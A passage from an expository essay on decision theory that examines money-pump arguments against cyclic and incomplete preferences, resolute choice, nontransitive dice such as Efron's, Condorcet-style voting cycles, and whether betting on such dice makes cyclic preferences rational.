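Gustafsson also builds a pump that works even if the candidate follows the rule. Suppose the candidate holds a ticket with equal chances of A, B and C. The dean offers to go away for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer, for $40, to replace A with C, B with A, or C with B. If the candidate's preferences are strong enough, he will accept whichever swap he is offered. Refusing to pay now would therefore leave him with equal chances of the three contracts and $40 poorer, while paying now leaves him with the same chances and only $20 poorer. So he pays, although he could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers. Self-regulation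 doesn't prevent this, because he would have chosen the free ticket over either result.

The weak point is how the candidate compares the two results. Gustafsson has him match equal chances of the same contract, so he compares A less $40 with A less $20. But he could also compare the results draw by draw. If he draws A, refusing now will get him C less $40, which he prefers to A, and he would likewise prefer the swapped contract if he drew B or C. He should then refuse the first payment, according to the dominance principle that Gustafsson applied to the three lotteries on one wheel. He can't satisfy both principles, which is a problem for his cyclic preferences, but he does have some reason not to pay.

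### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen, writing around 1990, is the best-known defender of resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and follows it even when she would have chosen differently without it. If the candidate resolves at the start of the upfront pump to refuse every offer, and does so, he keeps A without paying anything.

The difficulty comes at the last offer, where the agent could have C and prefers it to A. Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of what a resolute agent does at that point and rejects them all.

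The boldest answer is that the candidate acts against his preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational if the preference already reflects everything the candidate cares about. A defender can say that the plan serves the candidate's ends, because without it he would have lost $20. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason at the first offer, but by the last offer the candidate can abandon the plan and get C, which he would rather have.

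Perhaps, then, adopting the plan changes the candidate. It might make him prefer A to everything the dean can offer, but then he keeps his money only because his preferences are no longer cyclic. Or it might make him unable to accept the dean's offers, but people can usually break their plans. Gustafsson adds that changing or binding oneself is an extra option that the original problem didn't include. If we do include it, we can attach a cost that makes the candidate unwilling to use it. A defender of resolute choice may find this reply too quick, since people can ordinarily make up their minds at no cost.

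Another possibility is that the candidate cares about being steadfast. Some philosophers describe this as a second-order preference, a preference about his preferences. Gustafsson answers that anything that moves the candidate to act should already count among his overall preferences. That leaves the suggestion that he prefers "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having broken it". As with other attempts to remove a cycle by redescribing the options, the question is whether it is reasonable to care about the difference. Gustafsson thinks it is not, because the candidate's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply by the time he reaches the last offer. Even when he adopted the plan, he would have preferred to end up with C.

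This last point is especially damaging for someone with cyclic preferences. A dieter who resolves to skip dessert may be aiming for the evening she most wanted when she made the plan. The candidate has no favourite contract to aim for, because for each one there is another he prefers. He can explain why keeping A is better than paying for it, but not why he resolved to keep A rather than get C.

On the sixth and mildest account, the agent follows her plan as long as she doesn't prefer to depart from it. This doesn't help the candidate, because he prefers to depart from his plan at the last offer.

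#### Options that have gone

A simpler defence is that the candidate in the simple pump could refuse to pay $20 for A at the third offer because he remembers that he once had A for free. Gustafsson has said, in an online exchange about a similar proposal, that his objection doesn't depend on how good an agent's memory is. Even if the candidate remembers, he can no longer have A for free. His only remaining options are A⁻ and B, and he prefers A⁻. Holding out for B because he once had A for free would be like sitting through a dreadful film because one has paid for the ticket.

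In the upfront pump the candidate doesn't need to look back. He still holds A when the dean asks for the $20, and he might refuse because he hates being a money pump. Gustafsson answers that after refusing, the candidate can no longer be pumped. He would then have no special reason to turn down B, so he would take it. Since he knows this in advance, he should regard A as already lost and compare only A⁻ and B.

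These replies depend on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Backward induction also uses it, because the candidate predicts his choice at each offer from the options that would remain. Anyone who defends cyclic preferences by appeal to plans or past options has to reject this premise, unless he says that the plan changes what the agent prefers or is able to do. A defender who accepts the premise could instead deny that a strict preference survives some small fee, or that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. Gustafsson, who accepts the premise, has to reject the common thought that having decided to do something can be a reason to do it.

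The premise is most plausible when an agent would otherwise keep spending because of money already lost. It is less plausible when sticking to a plan would leave the agent better off, and a critic can fairly object that the resolute candidate keeps his $20 while the one who obeys the premise loses it. But an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and A to C also keeps the $20, and she never has to turn down anything she prefers. So the money saved by resolute choice is a weak reason to keep cyclic preferences.

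### Agents who can't compare their options

Plans are easier to defend when the agent has no preference to overcome. In a debate about artificial agents, Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose a course that is worse for them in some respect and better in none. His main example is an agent that can't compare a Fabergé egg with a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when the egg comes with a dollar less. It might trade the egg for the album, then the album for the egg less a dollar, and end up a dollar worse off. Thornley proposed that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. He argued that this policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming,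 and it uses backward induction. Gustafsson replied that the policy was the mildest form of resolute choice, which he had already rejected in his book. Once the agent has the album, the original egg is no longer available, so the agent has no reason to rule out the egg less a dollar. He added that the wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, since an agent could also avoid them by having complete preferences.

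Gustafsson's book describes a more elaborate pump for such agents. The exploiter first offers to leave the egg's owner alone for $1. If she refuses, he asks for $2, then offers the album for the egg, and finally offers the album minus a dollar for the egg. The owner can't compare the egg with the album, and adding or subtracting a small sum doesn't change that. The pump also needs a principle of precaution, under which an agent shouldn't take a path that might leave her with something worse than she could have now if it can't lead to anything she prefers.

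She might accept or refuse the last offer, so she risks ending up with the album less $1. Taking the album at the third offer is therefore safer. At the second offer she is choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. To avoid the risk of losing $2, she pays $1 at the start.

Thornley's policy removes both risks. The owner would never pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, and she would never take the album with a dollar less after turning it down. She can safely refuse to pay, and she never gives up anything she prefers. Her position is much stronger than that of the candidate, who can keep A for free only by turning down C.

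Gustafsson could still say that rationality doesn't require the agent to follow the policy, and his argument for completeness is about what rationality requires. Thornley is concerned with what advanced artificial agents will actually do, so it matters to him that they could adopt the policy without acting against their preferences. Gustafsson doesn't see why artificial agents, unlike others, should care about options that are no longer open. But even if they care only about the options still open, an agent with no preference between those options has to choose somehow, and it is hard to see why following a policy that avoids losses should be a worse way to choose than tossing a coin.

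The dispute affects the case for transitivity because Gustafsson relies on completeness when he extends his argument beyond cycles. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an online response to his book, emphasises this sort of dependence and provisionally rejects money-pump arguments. An agent who prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A with C violates transitivity, and Gustafsson rules out her preferences only because they are incomplete. If Thornley is right, she may escape. But the upfront pump against cycles doesn't rely on completeness, and Thornley's defence of his policy assumes that strict preferences are transitive, so that defence doesn't protect the candidate.

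## How can each of three dice beat the next in a circle?

The candidate's preferences ran in a circle because he judged some pairs of contracts by rank and another by salary. Some sets of three dice form a circle even though we judge every pair the same way, by which die is more likely to show the higher number. As with rock-paper-scissors, such a circle doesn't by itself make anyone's preferences cyclic.

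Suppose three dice have three equally likely faces each. Die A has the numbers 1, 4 and 4, die B has a 3 on every face, and die C has 2, 2 and 5. If each point is worth a million dollars, the dice are also lotteries:

- A pays $4m with chance 2/3 and $1m with chance 1/3.
- B pays $3m for sure.
- C pays $5m with chance 1/3 and $2m with chance 2/3.

The three dice are independent lotteries, so the roll of one gives no information about the roll of another. One die beats another if it is more likely to show the higher number than the lower.

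1. A against B: B always shows 3, so A wins when it shows a 4, which has a chance of 2/3.
2. B against C: B wins when C shows a 2, which also has a chance of 2/3.
3. C against A: C wins if it shows 5 (chance 1/3), whatever A shows. If it shows 2 (chance 2/3), it wins only when A shows 1 (chance 1/3). The total is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The numbers on each die add up to 9, so all three dice average 3, and each lottery has an expected value of $3m.

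A doesn't have to beat C just because A beats B and B beats C. On any single roll of all three dice, if A shows more than B and B shows more than C, then A shows more than C. But two events that each have a chance of 2/3 needn't happen together most of the time. Here they happen together only when A shows 4 and C shows 2, which has a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. On every other roll, C shows more than A.

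### Counting wins and ignoring their size

The circle also depends on what the comparison leaves out. This table gives C's lead over A for each of the nine equally likely pairs of faces:

| | A shows 1 | A shows 4 | A shows 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C shows 2 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| C shows 2 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| C shows 5 | +4 | +1 | +1 |

C beats A five times out of nine, but its wins and losses each total 8 points. The other two pairs also balance. A beats B by one point two times in three and loses by two points the third time, and B does the same against C.

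Three dice can each beat the next in a circle because we count how often each die wins and ignore the size of its leads. If we compared the dice by average lead, a circle would be impossible. A's average lead over B is A's average roll minus B's, so the average leads of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero and can't all be positive, whereas the differences in win counts don't have to add up to zero.

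For the same reason, we can change a die's average greatly without changing its chances. Repainting the 5 on C as 500 raises C's average from 3 to 168, but C still loses to B two times in three. Rooney (2025) shows this in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice* by renumbering dice with consecutive whole numbers. Every chance of winning stays the same as long as the faces keep their order from lowest to highest.

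The best-known example, a set of four six-sided dice that the statistician Bradley Efron devised in the 1960s, has unequal averages:

| Die | Faces | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4–0 die | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 8/3 | the 3 die |
| The 3 die | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | the 6–2 die |
| The 6–2 die | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10/3 | the 5–1 die |
| The 5–1 die | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | the 4–0 die |

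Each die beats the next with probability 2/3. The 4–0 die beats the 3 die whenever it shows a 4, and the 3 die beats the 6–2 die whenever the 6–2 die shows a 2. The 6–2 die beats the 5–1 die if it shows a 6 (1/3), or if it shows a 2 and the 5–1 die shows a 1 (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3). The 5–1 die beats the 4–0 die if it shows a 5 (1/2), or if it shows a 1 and the 4–0 die shows a 0 (1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6).

The 6–2 die has the highest average of the four but loses to the 3 die. In 300 rolls of that pair, the 3 die should win about 200 times, while the 6–2 die should finish about 100 points ahead. Which die is better depends on whether the prize goes to the winner of each roll or to the player with the most points. The 4–0 die has the lowest average but beats the 3 die.

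### Faces in the place of voters

The Marquis de Condorcet had already found in the eighteenth century that majority votes can run in a circle like this. Suppose three voters rank three candidates from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is transitive.

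The three lotteries fit this pattern exactly if we treat the possible rolls as voters. Since B always shows 3, only the faces of A and C vary, and their nine equally likely combinations give nine votes:

| A shows | C shows | Votes | Order, highest number first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | C, A, B |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | C, B, A |

A gets six of the nine votes against B, B gets six against C, and C gets five against A, which gives the chances of 2/3, 2/3 and 5/9. The dice have a definite order on every roll, just as every voter has a definite ranking, and the circle appears only when we count the votes pair by pair.

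One person's preferences can also form a cycle in this way. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, imagines someone comparing three universities on research, teaching and influence outside the university. If the rankings on the three criteria match those of Condorcet's voters, and she prefers whichever of two universities is ahead on more criteria, her preferences form a cycle. Nurmi thinks this makes the cycle intelligible, provided that the criteria matter about equally. But counting criteria ignores how far ahead each university is, just as counting wins does with dice. If one university is far ahead of another in research and slightly behind it in teaching and influence, it isn't obvious that she should prefer the other.

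Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, apply the comparison to risky options. They call one lottery "stochastically greater than" another when it is the more likely of the two to pay more. They point out that this relation isn't always transitive, and they defend some intransitive choices on that basis.

The voting comparison is closest for same-state lotteries, where a single event settles every lottery. On Gustafsson's coloured wheel, red, blue and green take the place of the three voters. The designer of same-state lotteries can freely choose what each one pays in each case. With independent lotteries, any payout of one can occur alongside any payout of another, which limits how often each lottery in a circle can beat the next.

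### How strong can a circle be?

On a single roll of three dice, at most two of these can be true: A rolls higher than B, B rolls higher than C, and C rolls higher than A. Their probabilities therefore add up to at most 2, so they can't all be above 2/3. Condorcet's three voters reach this limit, with a majority of exactly 2/3 for every pair.

Three independent lotteries can't reach it, and a small change to the running example shows how close they can come. Let A pay $4m with chance p and $1m otherwise, let B pay $3m for sure, and let C pay $2m with chance p and $5m otherwise. A beats B with chance p, and B beats C with chance p. A pays more than C only when A pays $4m and C pays $2m, which has a chance of p², so C beats A with chance 1 − p². Raising p strengthens the first two links and weakens the last. The weakest link is therefore strongest when all three are equal:

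p = 1 − p², which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

Trybuła (1961), in *On the paradox of three random variables*, found that in any circle of three independent options, at least one option's chance of beating the next must be 61.8% or less. In the original example, the lowest chance is C's against A, at 5/9, or about 55.6%. Any circle of three-faced dice that share no numbers must include a chance of 5/9, because their chances come in ninths and 6/9 is above 61.8%.

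In 1959 Trybuła and Hugo Steinhaus published the basic result that three independent random quantities can each have a better than even chance of exceeding the next in a circle. Hazła, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, credit Efron with discovering the phenomenon, but Trybuła and Steinhaus's result is older. Martin Gardner made Efron's dice famous in a 1970 *Scientific American* article, and Hazła and colleagues mention a report that Warren Buffett once tried to trick Bill Gates with dice of this kind.

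Longer circles allow stronger links. For n independent options, the highest chance that every link can have is

1 − 1/(4 cos²(π/(n + 2))).

The formula gives a ceiling of 61.8% for three options, 66.7% for four, 69.2% for five and 73.2% for ten, and the ceiling approaches 75% but never reaches it. Efron's four dice each beat the next with probability 2/3, which is therefore the best that four dice can do. Rooney, who credits the formula to Ilya Bogdanov and Andrzej Komisarski, proved that suitable dice exist for every fraction between one half and the ceiling. For three dice, the ceiling can't be written as a fraction, so ordinary dice can get arbitrarily close to it but can't reach it.

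The 75% limit also explains why coins can't form such a circle. *A Central Limit Theorem for intransitive dice* (2023) proves that fair dice with three or more faces can form circles of any length from three upwards without ties, but that two-faced dice never can. Two coins with no numbers in common can land in four equally likely ways, so one coin beats the other only if it wins in at least three of them, a chance of 75% or more. In any circle of independent options, at least one option has less than a 75% chance of beating the next.

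### How often circles occur

With three-faced dice, we can count every case. There are 35 different dice with numbers from 1 to 5, and 7,770 ways to pick three of them if we allow repeats. A, B and C form the only triple in which each die wins more than half the time against the next. No such triple exists with numbers from 1 to 4.

The count depends on how we treat ties. If a die only has to win more often than it loses, we can change one of B's 3s to a 2 and still have a circle. The new B beats C in four of the nine pairs of faces, loses in three and ties in two. If we don't use this looser rule, the count is one triple in 7,770.

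Circles become more common as the range of numbers grows, because ties become rarer. With an enormous range almost every triple has nine different numbers, and only their order matters. There are 280 ways to divide nine ranked numbers among three dice with three faces each, and five of them form a circle:

- 1, 7, 8; 4, 5, 6; 2, 3, 9 (the running example, with the ties between faces of the same die removed)
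- 1, 6, 8; 4, 5, 7; 2, 3, 9
- 1, 7, 8; 3, 5, 6; 2, 4, 9
- 1, 6, 8; 3, 5, 7; 2, 4, 9
- 2, 6, 7; 1, 5, 9; 3, 4, 8

In each set, each die beats the next one listed, and the last beats the first. The proportion of such circles approaches 5/280, or 1 in 56, so someone who picks three-faced dice at random will seldom get one.

### Dice with equal averages

Circles are much easier to find among dice that have the same average. Finkelstein and Thorp (2006), in *Nontransitive Dice With Equal Means*, study dice with the same range of numbers and the same total as an ordinary die. A six-sided die of this kind uses only the numbers 1 to 6, with repeats allowed, and its faces add up to 21. There are 32 such dice, including the ordinary one.

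The ordinary die neither beats nor loses to any of the others. A 5 on another die, for example, is higher than four of the ordinary die's faces and lower than one. In general, a face numbered k is higher than k − 1 of those faces and lower than 6 − k. Since the faces of each other die average 3.5, they beat an average of 2.5 of the ordinary die's faces and lose to an average of 2.5.

Finkelstein and Thorp proved that each of the remaining 31 dice loses to another of the 31, so there must be a circle. Suppose you start with any of them and keep moving to a die that beats the current one. Since there are only 31 dice, you eventually return to one you have already visited. That die and the ones you visited since form a circle of at least three, because no die beats itself and no two dice beat each other.

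The ordinary four-sided die has just four rivals, and they form a single circle. The die 4, 2, 2, 2 beats 4, 4, 1, 1, which beats 3, 3, 3, 1, which beats 3, 3, 2, 2, which beats 4, 2, 2, 2. Each die has a slight advantage over the next, winning two more of the sixteen possible pairs of faces than it loses.

#### Ten money managers

Finkelstein and Thorp use a circle of ten five-sided dice to describe ten money managers. None of the managers has any skill, and each earns the return on a common index plus a random error. Each manager's error is the roll of his die minus the die's average, multiplied by some constant, so all ten have the same expected return. But for every manager there is another who is more likely to beat him than to lose to him in any given period. Over enough periods, that other manager will almost certainly win most of the periods in which their results differ.

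An investor who called one manager better than another for being ahead more often would therefore be ranking equally good managers in a circle. Finkelstein and Thorp make the same point about golfers with equal expected scores. They also give an example that uses past returns and no probabilities. For three managers it looks like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager P | 1% | 2% | 0% |
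| Manager Q | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Manager R | 0% | 1% | 2% |

Manager Q did better than P in two years out of three, R did better than Q in two, and P did better than R in two. All three earned the same returns in a different order, so a client who stayed for all three years would have ended up with the same amount of money from any of them. This has the same structure as Condorcet's election, with years in place of voters. In the version with ten managers and ten years, each manager loses to the next in nine years out of ten. Ten independent lotteries in a circle cannot all lose to the next more than 73.2% of the time.

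### Do circles depend on equal averages?

Efron's dice show that a circle doesn't need equal averages. But among dice with many faces, whether the averages are equal greatly affects how often circles occur.

In *Intransitive Dice* (2013), Brian Conrey and four colleagues used a computer to study how often three dice form a circle. Each die had n faces, with numbers from 1 to n that added up to the same total as on an ordinary n-sided die. With four faces, only one of the ten possible sets of three different dice forms a circle. As the number of faces grew, the proportion seemed to approach 1/4. This is the proportion expected if the three comparisons were like three coin tosses, since two of the eight possible patterns of results are circles.

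An open online collaboration of mathematicians, writing as D. H. J. Polymath, proved this for a slightly different way of picking the dice in *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (2022). For large dice with equal totals, learning that A beats B and B beats C tells you almost nothing about whether A beats C. The proof works by showing that nearly every such die beats about half of the others and loses to about half, so almost none is strong or weak overall.

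Hazła and colleagues explain that when dice have many random faces and their totals may differ, the die with the higher total almost always beats the other. Ranking by total is transitive, so circles among such dice are very rare.

Hazła and colleagues found that equal averages alone don't explain the circles. The earlier work used numbers that were equally likely to fall anywhere in their range. Hazła and colleagues studied numbers from other continuous distributions, such as the bell curve. They again considered only dice with equal totals. Under mild conditions, the chance that three such dice form a circle falls to zero as the number of faces grows.

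This happens because a different total now decides the winner. Each number on a die has a percentile, the share of all numbers from the same distribution that fall below it, and the die with the higher percentile total almost always wins. Percentiles matter because a comparison of two dice depends only on the order of their faces, which percentiles record. When every number in the range is equally likely, percentiles rise at a constant rate as the numbers increase, so dice with equal totals also have equal percentile totals. Neither die then has an overall advantage, and the winner depends on the details of their faces. On a bell curve, percentiles don't rise at a constant rate, so dice with the same average can have different percentile totals and differ in strength.

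Elections are partly similar. Hazła and colleagues report that when a large number of voters rank three candidates at random, one candidate beats both others about 91.2% of the time, and the results form a circle the other 8.8%. Among elections in which every pairwise vote is almost tied, the share of circles rises to a quarter.

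## Does betting on such dice show that cyclic preferences can be rational?

A gambler who bets on dice A, B and C seems to have good reason to choose in a circle. Offered a $1 even-money bet on either A or B, she picks A, because it usually rolls higher. For the same reason, she picks B over C and C over A. She would also pay a small fee each time for the right to pick. So she appears to have cyclic preferences and to pay at every step, as the candidate did with the dean, even though it is sensible each time to back the die more likely to win.

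She looks like a money pump only until we count what she gets for her fees.

### Paying for three bets

An even-money bet pays her $1 if she wins and costs her $1 if she loses. If her chance of winning is p, her average profit is

p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) × $1.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2/3 | $1/3 |
| B against C | 2/3 | $1/3 |
| C against A | 5/9 | $1/9 |

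Suppose she pays 10 cents for each bet. Every bet is worth more than its fee, although C against A is worth only about 11 cents. Together the bets are worth 7/9 of a dollar, or about 78 cents, so after paying 30 cents in fees she still gains about 48 cents on average.

The candidate gave up each contract when he took the next one, so after three swaps he was back to the contract he started with. The gambler keeps all three bets and collects on all of them, and whoever takes the other side loses the 48 cents.

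She can lose money if she is unlucky, whereas the candidate's loss didn't depend on luck. Suppose a single roll of all three dice settles the three bets. In eight of the nine equally likely combinations of faces, she wins two bets and loses one, which leaves her 70 cents ahead after the fees. In the ninth, A shows 1 and C shows 5, so she wins only her bet on C and ends up $1.30 behind.

### Trading one bet for another

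To copy the dean, an exploiter would have to trade bets with the gambler before anyone rolls the dice. Each bet could be a ticket that names the die she backs and the opposing die. If she held the ticket "A against B", the exploiter would remind her that C beats A and offer her C instead, for 10 cents.

His offer depends on which two dice will be rolled. If they are still A and B, a bet on C is worthless because C won't be rolled. If C replaces A, her new ticket is "C against B", which loses 33 cents on average, whereas her old one gained 33 cents. If he also replaces B with A, she gets "C against A". She would pick this bet if C and A were the only dice available, but it is worth only 11 cents, so she keeps the ticket she has.

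If she starts with "C against A", she will pay up to 22 cents to exchange it for "B against C". She won't pay anything to exchange that for "A against B", which is worth the same, and she would want 22 cents to go back to "C against A". The exploiter can therefore sell her one improvement, but then she has no reason to pay again. Each ticket has a single value, so her preferences among the tickets can't be cyclic.

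Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, make the same point with races between two runners. Runner A beats B with a chance of 55%, B beats C with a chance of 60%, and C beats A with a chance of 65%. At $1 stakes, bets on these favourites have expected values of 10, 20 and 30 cents. Someone who has backed A against B would pay to switch to C against A, but would then stop, because that is the best of the three bets. The runners come from Colin Blyth, who called their cycle a paradox in 1972. Bar-Hillel and Margalit disagree, because the bettor always wants the best chance of winning his bet.

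They do find one remaining drawback. If the runners meet in a knockout, whoever draws up the schedule can favour one of them. To help B, the organiser can have C race A first, because C will probably win and B is the favourite against C. But the organiser's power over the runners' chances doesn't make the bettor pay to get back where he started.

#### One opponent at a time

The dice also fall into an order as soon as we fix the opponent's die. This table shows the gambler's average profit on a $1 bet if she knows which die her opponent will roll and may pick any of the three for herself, including a copy of the opponent's:

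| Opponent's die | She rolls A | She rolls B | She rolls C | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −$1/3 | +$1/9 | C, A, B |
| B | +$1/3 | 0 | −$1/3 | A, B, C |
| C | −$1/9 | +$1/3 | 0 | B, C, A |

Each ranking is transitive, and together they are the rankings of the three voters in Condorcet's paradox. We get a cycle only by taking one comparison from each row: A over B when the opponent has B, B over C when the opponent has C, and C over A when the opponent has A.

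If she doesn't know which die she will face and considers all three equally likely, she can average each column. A then gains about 7 cents, B breaks even and C loses about 7 cents, so she ranks them in that order. Any other estimate of the opponent's choice would also give her one number for each die, and therefore a transitive ranking, as happened with rock, paper and scissors.

### What is the gambler choosing between?

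A natural conclusion is that her preferences were never cyclic. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, among others, holds that she is choosing "A against B" rather than die A. On this description, her three choices involve six different options. She prefers "A against B" to "B against A", "B against C" to "C against B", and "C against A" to "A against C". No option appears in more than one of these preferences, so together they cannot violate transitivity.

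Bar-Hillel and Margalit say that choices may cycle even when preferences don't. A chess player prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, but he has to choose between moves. If he moves his knight, we wouldn't conclude that he likes moving his knight better than moving his bishop, since the better move depends on the position. Similarly, the gambler wants to win, and which die is better depends on the opponent's die. Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996) also distinguish choices from preferences, and hold that intransitive choices imply intransitive preferences only if a preference is nothing more than what someone's choices reveal. Bar-Hillel and Margalit admit that their claim is hard to prove, because they can't say how to find out what people prefer independently of what they choose.

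Saying that the gambler faced a different pair of dice each time is also a bad defense, because every test of transitivity compares choices from different pairs. In their 1957 textbook, Luce and Howard Raiffa define the requirement this way: if someone prefers A when choosing between A and B, and B when choosing between B and C, she should prefer A when choosing between A and C. As Broome warned, if a change of pair were enough to turn A into a new option, no set of choices would violate transitivity.

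#### The objection to redescribing options

A critic of transitivity can appeal to this. Anand (1993), in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference*, argues that rational preferences need not be transitive. In a 1990 paper he had proved that we can redescribe any intransitive behaviour as transitive and any transitive behaviour as intransitive, a result he called a translation theorem.

A description can create a cycle as well as remove one. Suppose a woman prefers hot tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to iced tea. Her preferences contain no cycle. But someone who records both kinds of tea as "tea" will report that she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. Anand objects that a theorist who may choose the description after seeing the behaviour can reach whichever verdict he likes.

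The complaint is serious, but the gambler has a good answer to it. The bet specified both dice before she chose, so "A against B" wasn't invented afterwards to rescue her, and she needed to know both dice to work out her chances. In this game, die A is a lottery over money only when paired with an opposing die. "A against B" is an ordinary lottery that wins $1 with chance 2/3 and loses $1 with chance 1/3. We can describe its outcomes as winning or losing a dollar, without mentioning rejected alternatives.

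#### A fund manager's bonus

Settling on one description is harder when the chosen option also has a value of its own. Suppose a fund manager must put her clients' money into one of two assets, and her employer will pay her a $90,000 bonus if the asset she picks earns more than the one she turns down. If three assets pay like lotteries A, B and C, she will pick A over B, B over C and C over A.

A client who looks at the fund sees asset A, with the same possible payouts, whether the manager turned down B or C to get it. To the client, the manager seems to be choosing investments in a circle. The manager can reply that she is choosing between chances of a bonus. Her bonus averages $60,000 when she picks A over B or B over C, and $50,000 when she picks C over A. She ranks those amounts in the normal way, preferring more money to less.

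Both descriptions fit her choices, but they differ in who stands to lose. Suppose her employer compares her asset with whatever she turned down last. A dealer offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and charges the fund a small fee for each swap. She accepts each offer because, as far as she knows, it may be the last, and accepting gives her a better chance of the bonus than refusing. After three swaps the clients own A again, but their fund has paid three fees.

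The clients have lost money in the same way as the candidate, but nobody involved needs to have cyclic preferences. The manager wants her bonus, and the clients would have told her to leave the fund alone. The bonus scheme is at fault because it rewards her for something her clients don't care about. So when we ask whether a pattern of choices loses money, we also have to ask whose money it loses and what the person choosing wanted.

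### Which differences should count?

If only some redescriptions are legitimate, we need a way to tell which. Gustafsson's rule, discussed earlier with Maurice's holidays, is to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. By this rule, the gambler can treat backing A against B and backing A against C as different options, because A wins two times in three against B but only four times in nine against C, and anyone who wants the dollar may care about that. The coffee drinker's one-lump cup has the same taste and the same sugar whether the other cup has two lumps or three, so it is the same option in both comparisons unless she can name something else that she may reasonably care about.

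Gustafsson also needs the rule to answer a subtler objection. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because he would find it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. Suppose we describe his first option as "home when the only alternative is Rome". He can never choose between that option and mountaineering, because mountaineering would then be an alternative too. So if he claims to prefer mountaineering to that option, his preferences are cyclic, but no exploiter could offer him the trades that would test them.

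According to Gustafsson, Maurice may care about the alternative only because it affects whether staying home is cowardly. "Home when the only alternative is Rome" is then the same option as "home without cowardice". Maurice could face a choice between mountaineering and home without cowardice, perhaps after a summer of dangerous climbs had settled any doubt about his courage. If he would still choose mountaineering, while preferring home without cowardice to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, his preferences really are cyclic and the money pump applies.

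One objection is that the rule contradicts itself. If rationality requires the coffee drinker who cares only about taste to be indifferent between neighbouring cups, then the rule seems to treat the one-lump cup as the same as the two-lump cup, and the two-lump cup as the same as the three-lump cup. It would follow that the one-lump and three-lump cups are the same, but she can taste the difference between them. Gustafsson answers that she can tell neighbouring cups apart indirectly. One lump tastes different from three but two lumps don't, so she can distinguish one lump from two by comparing each with three.

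The rule isn't neutral between the two sides, because we have to know what it is rational to care about before we can apply it. Someone like Temkin, who thinks an option's value can depend on what we compare it with, may say that the comparison itself is worth caring about. The rule therefore does little to refute a determined opponent, but it is sensible to expect the opponent to explain what is better about one cup of coffee because a different cup stood next to it.

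Without any limit, both the requirement and the money pump would stop working. The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* considers options that are complete histories of the world, specified in every detail. According to the post, rationality seems to require very little of preferences between such histories, and we can't use money pumps to criticise them. Real decisions take place over time and never offer a choice between whole histories. An agent who pays to get contract A back also never returns to an earlier history, because her trades are part of the history she ends up with.

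### Cycles that don't involve betting

Bar-Hillel and Margalit collect cases in which choosing in a circle looks reasonable. They distinguish choices whose value depends on the rejected option, such as the gambler's, from choices that people merely make by comparing options. Several of the cases resemble the gambler's bets but are quite different.

#### Princes and apartments

In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward imagines a princess who must marry one of three princes and will be offered a choice of two. She decides to pick whichever of the two would beat the other in a boxing match. In past fights, A always beat B, B always beat C, and C always beat A, so her preferences are cyclic. Edward considers them rational if we grant her criterion.

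But we shouldn't grant the criterion so easily. The gambler wins money if her die wins, whereas the princess gets a husband whether or not the princes ever box. Prince A is the same man whether she passed over B or C to marry him. If she were engaged to A and would pay a little to exchange him for C, then C for B, and then B for A, she would end up engaged to A again with less money. Her case would resemble the gambler's if she wanted above all to see her fiancé win a fight against the man she turned down. Without some such aim, the cycle in the boxing records gives her no reason to have cyclic preferences among the princes.

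An example by Johanna Thoma, which Edward also reports, doesn't involve a contest at all. Thoma is comparing three apartments:

| Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m² | a garden | 5 minutes |
| 70 m² | a skyline, a lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| 100 m² | a brick wall | 30 minutes |

Suppose someone choosing among three apartments prefers the middle-sized one to the smallest for its size and view, the largest to the middle-sized one for its size and commute, and the smallest to the largest for its view and commute. In each pair, she prefers the apartment that is better in two of the three respects. Each reason sounds sensible, but an apartment's size, view and commute don't depend on which apartment she compared it with. Redescribing the options therefore can't remove her cycle, and she needs another answer to the money-pump argument.

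Bar-Hillel and Margalit defend choices of this sort as shortcuts. Counting advantages is quicker than deciding how many minutes of commuting a view of a lake is worth, and if the apartments are almost equally good, a wrong choice does little harm. They compare the method to rounding in arithmetic. This is a good defence of using a rough method when time is short. But someone who counts advantages needn't believe that her circular verdicts are her real preferences, just as someone who rounds doesn't believe that the rounded figures are exact. If a landlord began charging her to move round the circle, it would be worth taking the time to work out which apartment she wanted.

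#### Choosing for other people

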